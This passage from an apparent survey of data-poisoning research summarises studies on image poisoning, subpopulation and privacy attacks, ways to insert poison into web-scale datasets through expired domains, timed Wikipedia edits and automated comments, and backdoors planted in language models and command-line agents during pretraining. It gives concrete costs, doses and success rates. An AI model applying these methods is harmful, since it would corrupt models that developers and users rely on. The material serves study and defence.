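If the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training and the steps are small enough, every step also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker can enforce alignment at only one set of weights, but in a test on ResNet-18 the alignment stayed positive throughout training.

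The attack succeeded on 90% of newly trained ResNet-18 networks when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. MetaPoison succeeded on 42.5%, and using the feature-collision objective to design the poison instead lowered the rate to 1.25%. These averages come from only ten targets. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, the attack worked 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 levels. Designing the poison took less than four hours on one GPU, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

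Developers usually crop, shift and flip training images at random, which can destroy a carefully tuned pattern. Poison designed without allowing for this succeeded only 32.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, but applying the same random changes during design raised the rate to about 91%. The victim's architecture also matters. In a benchmark with a limit of 8 levels, poison designed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that network and 8% of the time on the older VGG11. Designing the poison on six surrogate networks of three types raised the VGG11 rate to 35%. *Witches' Brew* also tested a poisoned ImageNet on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing their design. The trained model ranked the wrong label first in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

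These methods are still in use. *SAGE* (2026), which introduces a way of cleaning training data, tests it against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. *Winter Soldier* (2025) extends indirect poisoning to language models. Average success rates are a poor guide to the risk to any particular image. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds that some images are much harder to attack than others, and offers measures of difficulty that a defender can calculate from a clean model without knowing the attack.

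### Attacking a whole group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced the subpopulation attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They measure target damage, the rise in the error rate within the targeted subpopulation, and collateral damage, the rise outside it. They assume the attacker cannot see the victim's training data but has a separate dataset of the same kind.

The attacker can choose a group in two ways. If the data has annotations such as age, race or education, the attacker can pick a combination of their values. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate model, uses it to compute features for a separate dataset, and runs a clustering algorithm that divides that dataset into about 100 groups of similar samples. The poison consists of ordinary samples from the chosen group, all given the same wrong label. The attack is therefore not clean-label, although the inputs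 look normal. The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the size of the group, not the size of the whole dataset. A typical attack adds one poisoned sample for each group member in the training set.

At that dose, about 180 poisoned images among 25,000 from CIFAR-10 raised the error rate of the five worst-hit clusters by an average of 62 percentage points in a pretrained network with all its layers retrained. Error outside the targeted clusters rose by 1.3 points. In a smaller network trained from scratch, the targeted clusters' error rate rose by an average of 33 points. Attacks on groups chosen by annotation usually did less harm, but they can single out a demographic group. On census data, two poisoned samples per group member reduced an income classifier's accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%.

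Some groups are much easier to harm than others. A group that the network already separates from the rest is a good target, because the network can learn the wrong label for it without changing its other decisions. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered the data by the last layer's features, the five worst-hit groups suffered 33 points of damage, compared with 19 points when they clustered raw pixels. Groups near the decision boundary, where the model has little confidence, should also be easier to harm. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they learn separate rules for more groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the census data still differed widely in how easy they were to harm when the attacker optimised the inputs as well as the labels.

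Optimising the inputs helped most against small models. On a face dataset where the victim retrained only its last layer, influence functions raised average target damage from 8 to 39 points, but each attack took over five hours. When the victim retrained all layers, the calculation was too slow to finish, and a faster approximation did worse than plain label flipping.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences. Suppose the data consist of $k$ separate groups and the learner assigns each group's label using only that group's samples. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ of the $n$ samples. If the attacker adds an equal number of mislabelled samples to that group, the learner cannot determine which half is genuine. Real networks do not fit this description exactly, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. A developer with a trusted, carefully annotated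 test set could also notice the damage.

Poisoning can also target groups of language model users. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes poisoned instruction data that link a style of writing to harmful output, so a prompt's dialect can cause that output without an unusual trigger word.

### Making a model leak other people's data

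Poisoning can also make a model reveal more about the unpoisoned records in its training set. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect, starting with membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on a particular record. If the training set comes from a medical trial, membership alone may reveal a diagnosis.

The attacker needs poison that makes the model's prediction for the record depend more on whether the original is in the training set. Adding only correct copies would not do this, because the model would then fit the record with or without the original. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among the three nearest training samples. The attacker adds two exact copies of the record, one labelled correctly and one wrongly, and a slightly altered third copy with the wrong label. If the original is in the training set, the nearest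 three are the original and the two exact copies, and the correct label wins. If it is absent, the altered copy takes its place and the wrong label wins.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked neural networks by adding several copies of the target record, all with the same wrong label. The correctly labelled original then becomes an outlier with a strong effect on the model. Without poison, a network's confidence that one CIFAR-10 picture showed a ship was between 99.98% and 100%, whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% if the training set included the correctly labelled original and from 0% to 2.4% if it did not. Across 250 pictures, adding eight copies of each raised the share of training-set members that the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The pictures that were least exposed without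 poisoning lost the most privacy. Using a different wrong label for each copy backfired, because the model then had low confidence in every label and including the original made little difference.

The same idea can expose secrets in text. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on about three million tokens from Wikipedia, plus one passage that ended in a random six-digit number. The attacker added 64 copies of the passage, each with zeros in place of the number. When the attacker could also choose unusual wording for the text before the number, finding it took a median of 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. With ordinary wording, poisoning reduced the number of guesses only by a factor of about 3.5. The attacker also had to know at least eight tokens of the text before the secret. Membership inference likewise requires knowing the record,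 or something very similar, in advance.

Later work applies these methods to newer systems. *TabPATE* (2026) tests models that classify table rows from examples in their input. Adding 20 mislabelled copies of a row to those examples raised the average membership inference score from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This changes the model's input, not its weights, so it is not strictly training-set poisoning. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) uses poison to make large language models reveal chosen training data that the attacker has not seen. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) targets a company's proprietary fine-tuning data with poisoned contributions on a chosen topic. It also cites a 2024 study in which poisoned pretraining data made a model leak more personal information from its later fine-tuning data. The attacker did not need access to that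 private data.

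## Getting poisoned content into web-scale datasets

The attacks described so far start with poisoned samples already in the training set. An outsider who wants to poison a web-scale dataset first has to get the samples into it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that most earlier research had taken this step for granted. They showed that an attacker often doesn't have to guess which pages a dataset's builders will collect, because of how builders share large datasets.

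### Lists of addresses and periodic snapshots

LAION-5B, like many public datasets, provides web addresses instead of the content itself. It lists five billion images, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage maintainers from hosting copies. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the images from the original websites. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the developers of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

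People who download a dataset from a list of image addresses and captions trust that each address still serves the image the maintainer saw. The list fixes only the address and caption, so whoever controls the website can change the image at any time. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the image after the maintainer has compiled the list and before users download the data.

The other common form is a snapshot, in which a curator copies many pages and distributes the copy. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both publish snapshots regularly. Later changes to the pages don't affect a snapshot, but its users trust that the pages were free of malicious content when the curator copied them. On a site that anyone can edit, moderators need time to notice vandalism. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker exploits this delay by making a malicious edit just before the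 curator copies the page.

### Buying expired domains

An attacker can take over a listed domain when its owner stops renewing it. The attacker doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, because every download made while the attacker owns the domain will include the attacker's files.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which tend to be expensive and slow to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table also includes three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper. The last two columns give minimum values.

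| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | – |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
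| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | – |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | – |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some domains expired in the meantime, so on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M for $60 a year.

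The attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many people still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request for twelve months from August 2022 and served no images. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests there were for those images. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number may be higher, because they did not count downloads spread over several IP addresses.

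### Poisoning an image-text model without changing captions

The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. Earlier attacks on image-text models had assumed control over both. Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the images alone was enough to poison CLIP, a type of model that converts images and text into lists of numbers. Training brings each image's numbers close to those of its caption. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class name whose numbers are closest to the image's.

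"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" simulated attacks on ten target classes, such as "apple", in a private copy of LAION-400M. For each class, it replaced 1,000 images with one unrelated picture and kept the original captions, which all contained the class name. Each attack changed about 0.00025% of the dataset. The replaced images came from domains that were for sale, and buying the domains for all ten attacks would have cost less than $1,000. The trained model classified the picture as the target class in 60% of the attacks.

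A second test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to detect sexual and other unsuitable images. Ten harmless pictures each replaced 1,000 images whose captions the dataset's index marked as unsafe. The filter then misclassified 90% of the harmless pictures as unsafe. An attacker could use this method to block a particular picture.

The success rates are rough because they come from ten pictures per test and a single training run. The attacker also used exact copies, which a developer who removes duplicate images would probably notice. But the tests show that checking the original images does not help against split-view poisoning. LAION's maintainers used CLIP to filter out images that did not fit their captions, but a picture swapped in afterwards never goes through that filter.

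Researchers still download datasets from lists of web addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a crawl of DataComp, another large image-text list, that had tried 372 million addresses by early April 2026 and retrieved a file from 76% of them. Text datasets can have the same weakness. Users of *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, have to fetch the documents from their original addresses. In August 2026, 36% of its web pages were still available, with the share rising from 19% for pages archived in February 2013 to 75% for those archived in June 2025. Most dead links are no use to an attacker, because a page can disappear while its owner keeps the domain. Some maintainers, including those of LAION-400M, now publish cryptographic hashes that let users detect changed files.

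### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's rules forbid crawling the live site, so developers train on its official snapshots. In 2022, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day to make. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. Carlini and colleagues used this regularity to predict when a given article would be copied.

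Let $t_0$ be the start of the current snapshot, which Wikimedia announces on a public status page, and let $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ be the start of the previous one. If the previous snapshot copied article $i$ at time $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, and the programs run at about the same speed each time, the predicted time for the current snapshot is

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + \big(t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}\big)$$

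Wikimedia doesn't publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, but the attacker can estimate it from the public edit history. The program must have copied the article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. These edits may be days apart, but edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap. If the snapshot includes an edit to one article, the program must have copied all later articles in the block after that edit was made. If the snapshot lacks an edit, the program must have copied all earlier articles before that edit was made. Fitting a straight line through the resulting intervals gave estimates with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within about 30 minutes of times estimated afterwards in the same way.

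An attacker has to edit shortly before the snapshot, so that moderators don't have time to undo the change before it is captured. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edits to measure how quickly moderators act, relying on the comments that editors leave when they undo a change. About half of these reversals came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour.

To combine the two risks, suppose the attacker makes every edit at $\hat t_i + a$, where $a$ shifts all the edits earlier or later. Let $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ be the earliest and latest times at which the snapshot could have copied article $i$, and let $r_i(a)$ be the chance that someone reverts the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. Over a set $D$ of articles, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

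$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-r_i(a)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i+a\le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise. The bound is conservative because it counts only edits that are made before the earliest possible copying time and survive until the latest. With the best choice of $a$, the bound is 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

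Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

An attacker is unlikely to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia in practice, because that would require editing every article, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses. Carlini and colleagues also chose the best value of $a$ with hindsight. The figure is more useful as a rough lower bound on the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through. An attacker targeting only a few articles could improve the odds by repeating the edit whenever a moderator removes it. All of these estimates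 come from past records, because the researchers considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a test. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) later cited the 6.5% figure as evidence that poisoning a language model's pretraining data is practical.

Wikimedia has since changed the process. In January 2026 it stopped the mid-month snapshots and introduced a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The new system builds exports from internal tables of page text instead of copying articles one by one. One of these tables, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, holds the current version of every page and is updated daily. The 2022 estimates therefore don't apply directly to the new exports. However,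 Wikimedia kept the part of the old system that produces the files of current articles, so the timing of those files may still be predictable.

### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, which an attacker can neither buy cheaply nor edit freely. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could reach these sites by posting comments automatically on a large number of pages. The attacker cannot know which pages will end up in a training set, so they estimated the probability that any one attempt succeeds:

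$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured})\times P(\text{not filtered})$$

Each factor after the first is conditional on success at the previous steps.

A page is **injectable** if it has a place for comments. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

A comment is **captured** if it remains after software extracts the main text from the page's code, which removes menus and other clutter and sometimes comments. Graf and colleagues took archived pages, replaced existing comments with short poisoned questions and answers, and ran the extraction tool used for Dolma 3. The poisoned text survived 71.9% of the time.

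A page is **not filtered** if it passes the rest of Dolma 3's processing. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with comments. An English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so about 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%. The filters score the page as a whole, so a short comment makes little difference. Having a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve their survival rate.

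The overall probability is

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Suppose the attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset, the number that was enough for the language model backdoor mentioned earlier. This takes about $250/0.0013$, or 190,000, attempts. But an attempt here includes visiting a page and finding that it doesn't take comments. The attacker would have to post on only 3.4% of the pages, which comes to roughly 6,300 comments.

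The estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low. The 3.4% includes every page with a comment system, and many of these require an account. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. An attacker restricted to such forms would have to visit about 820,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, and a crawler would have to return to the page while the comment was still there. The study could not measure these losses because it simulated the poisoning on archived pages to avoid harming real sites. It posted live comments only on private test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, where the default settings let automated tools post without an account.

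Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. A meaningless trigger string survived in only 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore hinders backdoors with artificial triggers much more than it hinders false claims in ordinary language. In the group's training experiments, comments containing such claims shifted the preferences of small language models.

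### Why advertisements fail

An attacker can easily buy advertising space on thousands of other people's websites through an advertising network, but the text seems unlikely to end up in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

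A crawler that runs scripts collects little more advertising text. On 10,000 pages loaded in a full browser, 76% of the ad slots contained a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but this was stray code and topic suggestions generated by Google, with nothing from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that site owners insert themselves. Their text may well reach a training set, but the owner normally has to approve each one, so they are hard to place at scale.

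### How much depends on the filters

The 5.5% survival rate comes from Dolma 3's filters alone, and other developers filter differently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several published pipelines on material that opponents of AI produce to disrupt training. One source was Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent technical text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to serve to AI crawlers. The pipeline for the DCLM dataset kept 0.1% of this text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. These rates are for whole pages, so they cannot replace the 5.5% in the calculation for comments, but they suggest the result could be very different for another dataset.

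Much of the difference comes from formatting. Zhang and colleagues also tested nonsense pages modelled on a blogger's "tarpit", a maze of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages when paragraphs ended in a full stop and 16.4% when they didn't.

They also checked one of their estimates against a real dataset. Common Crawl had archived some pages from the website of the developer of Nepenthes, another tarpit. In their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages survived. They then searched the part of the published FineWeb dataset that came from two crawls containing 36 such pages, and found one of them.

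## Poisoning language model pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model during pretraining hardly changed with the model's size. Early research had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. Since developers train larger models on more text, this would make larger models harder to poison. At 0.1% of the corpus and 20 training tokens per parameter, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion.

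### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing power. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, from different random starting points.

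Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents teaches the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because a website owner could put the trigger on a page to stop language models from using that page.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

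$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. The group counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded by then.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the 13-billion-parameter model's. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents. The smallest model showed the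 weakest effect from 250 documents, even though they made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's.

### Changing the share of poison directly

In most of these runs, larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that used less compute, in which they kept the model the same and changed only the data.

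In one experiment, researchers resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from its halfway point. The backdoor switched the output from English to German after a three-word trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model processed, and the amount of clean text in between made little difference. The stage of training didn't matter much either. At the same learning rate, the model learned the backdoor in about four fully poisoned batches from checkpoints about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining.

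The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Training averages the gradient over a whole batch, here 1,024 sequences, before updating the weights. A hundred poisoned samples in one batch therefore contribute to only one update, while the same samples spread over a hundred batches contribute to a hundred updates, each building on the previous ones. If they are right, this favours outside attackers, because their few hundred documents would usually be scattered across separate batches.

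The group found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that had already gone through post-training, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Their results roughly fit the formula

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same results, but they would have to be nearly as flat. The learning rate mattered far more. When the group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

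These backdoors are all simple, and the study didn't put its poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the research, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for harder goals, such as getting a model to write insecure code.

### What survives post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether poison from pretraining survives both steps. Its models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant.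 They used the chat formats of five existing models, because a real attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would choose.

The study tested four attacks, each on its own set of models:

- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones.
- **Prompt stealing.** The trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could include a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a handwritten request for the same text did in clean models.
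- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by any consistent measure.
- **Belief manipulation.** The poison favoured one product over another or asserted a false fact, without any trigger. This bias also survived.

The jailbreak probably failed because safety training directly counters it by pairing many harmful requests with refusals, whereas ordinary post-training has no examples of how to respond after a gibberish trigger. Two other results fit this explanation. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the switch to German almost disappeared. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO on harmlessness data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning on refusals.

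The jailbreak result may also reflect the models' limited capability. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, which a clean model did not do. Post-training therefore had not fully removed the attack's effects, and a more capable model might have produced a usable answer.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. The attack clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The two studies are therefore compatible, although one reports a percentage and the other a number of documents.

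### Brand preferences and false facts

Belief manipulation can affect anyone who asks about the topic, because it needs no trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested this attack on 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. The poison contained 40 differently worded questions about each pair, and the test used ten others. After post-training, the poisoned models gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability more often than clean models did. One poisoned model wrote that California is larger than Texas and gave false areas for both states to support the claim.

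In training experiments from their work on poisoned web comments, Graf and colleagues got a much weaker result after post-training. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the first company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the rise over a clean model, in percentage points, before and after supervised fine-tuning. The token counts follow from their use of roughly 40 training tokens per parameter.

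| Parameters | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Rise before | Rise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Poison written as plain text, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", had no effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

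No experiment has isolated why the two studies differ. The chat format can't fully explain it, since Graf and colleagues' results in the table come from poison with "User" and "Assistant" labels. The amount of post-training doesn't obviously explain it either, because Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, without DPO. The two groups also used different instruction data, and Graf and colleagues' models were mostly smaller.

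Graf and colleagues' poison may also have been too repetitive. They used only 40 example texts for each pair of companies. The largest model's training data contained 52 million poisoned tokens, or 1.3 million per example, so each short text must have appeared more than 10,000 times. The model may have learned a preference tied closely to those wordings, and fine-tuning may then have easily overwritten it. However, the preference did generalise to some extent, since the model showed it on new test questions.

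A model that repeats false medical claims could do more harm than one that favors a brand. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, a public text corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced more harmful medical content than unpoisoned models but did equally well on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning to a developer.

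Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It extracts medical claims from an answer, such as that a drug treats a particular disease, and flags any it can't find in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 85.7%. These figures imply that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The method doesn't require knowing anything about the poison, but it depends on the knowledge graph being complete and up to date.

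### Making an agent run the attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent operating a computer's command line downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server whenever it encounters a trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned at most 0.1% of the data. All models then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

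They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed example chats in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, for instance in a routine note about a software change. The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

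| Poison | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Stated rule | Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Example chats | File path | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Example chats | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most successful combination produced the command in about half of individual attempts. The file paths in the test had never appeared in the poison. Without a trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they performed as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

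This backdoor worked much more often after post-training. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command for 30% of prompts with a trigger path. This rose to 92% after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the pretrained model not yet having learned the chat format used in the test. They suggest that the prose documents teach the rule as a fact, which the model can apply in any format and which clean post-training never contradicts, whereas example chats may teach only a habit of responding, which new chats can replace. The prose documents also covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which may have helped the model generalise the rule.

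Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the attack's success rate was zero each time. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. These results mean that some kinds of backdoor need more than 250 documents, but they don't directly contradict Souly and colleagues, partly because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. In the 100-billion-token corpus, 250 of them amount to about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the earlier total. The behaviour was also more complicated, and each result came from a single training run.

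The command was still a fixed string. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a different vulnerability into each program a coding agent edits. Hidden loyalties would also have to adapt in this way.

### Planting text that never appears in the corpus

All the attacks described so far in this section put the trigger, the response or the false claim into the training data, where a search might find it. *Winter Soldier* showed that a model can learn a response to a secret prompt when neither of them appears in the corpus. The method adapts the gradient matching that the *Witches' Brew* attack used on images. For a secret prompt $x_s$ and response $y_s$, the attacker looks for a poisoned text $x_p$ that maximises

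$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_p)\Big)$$

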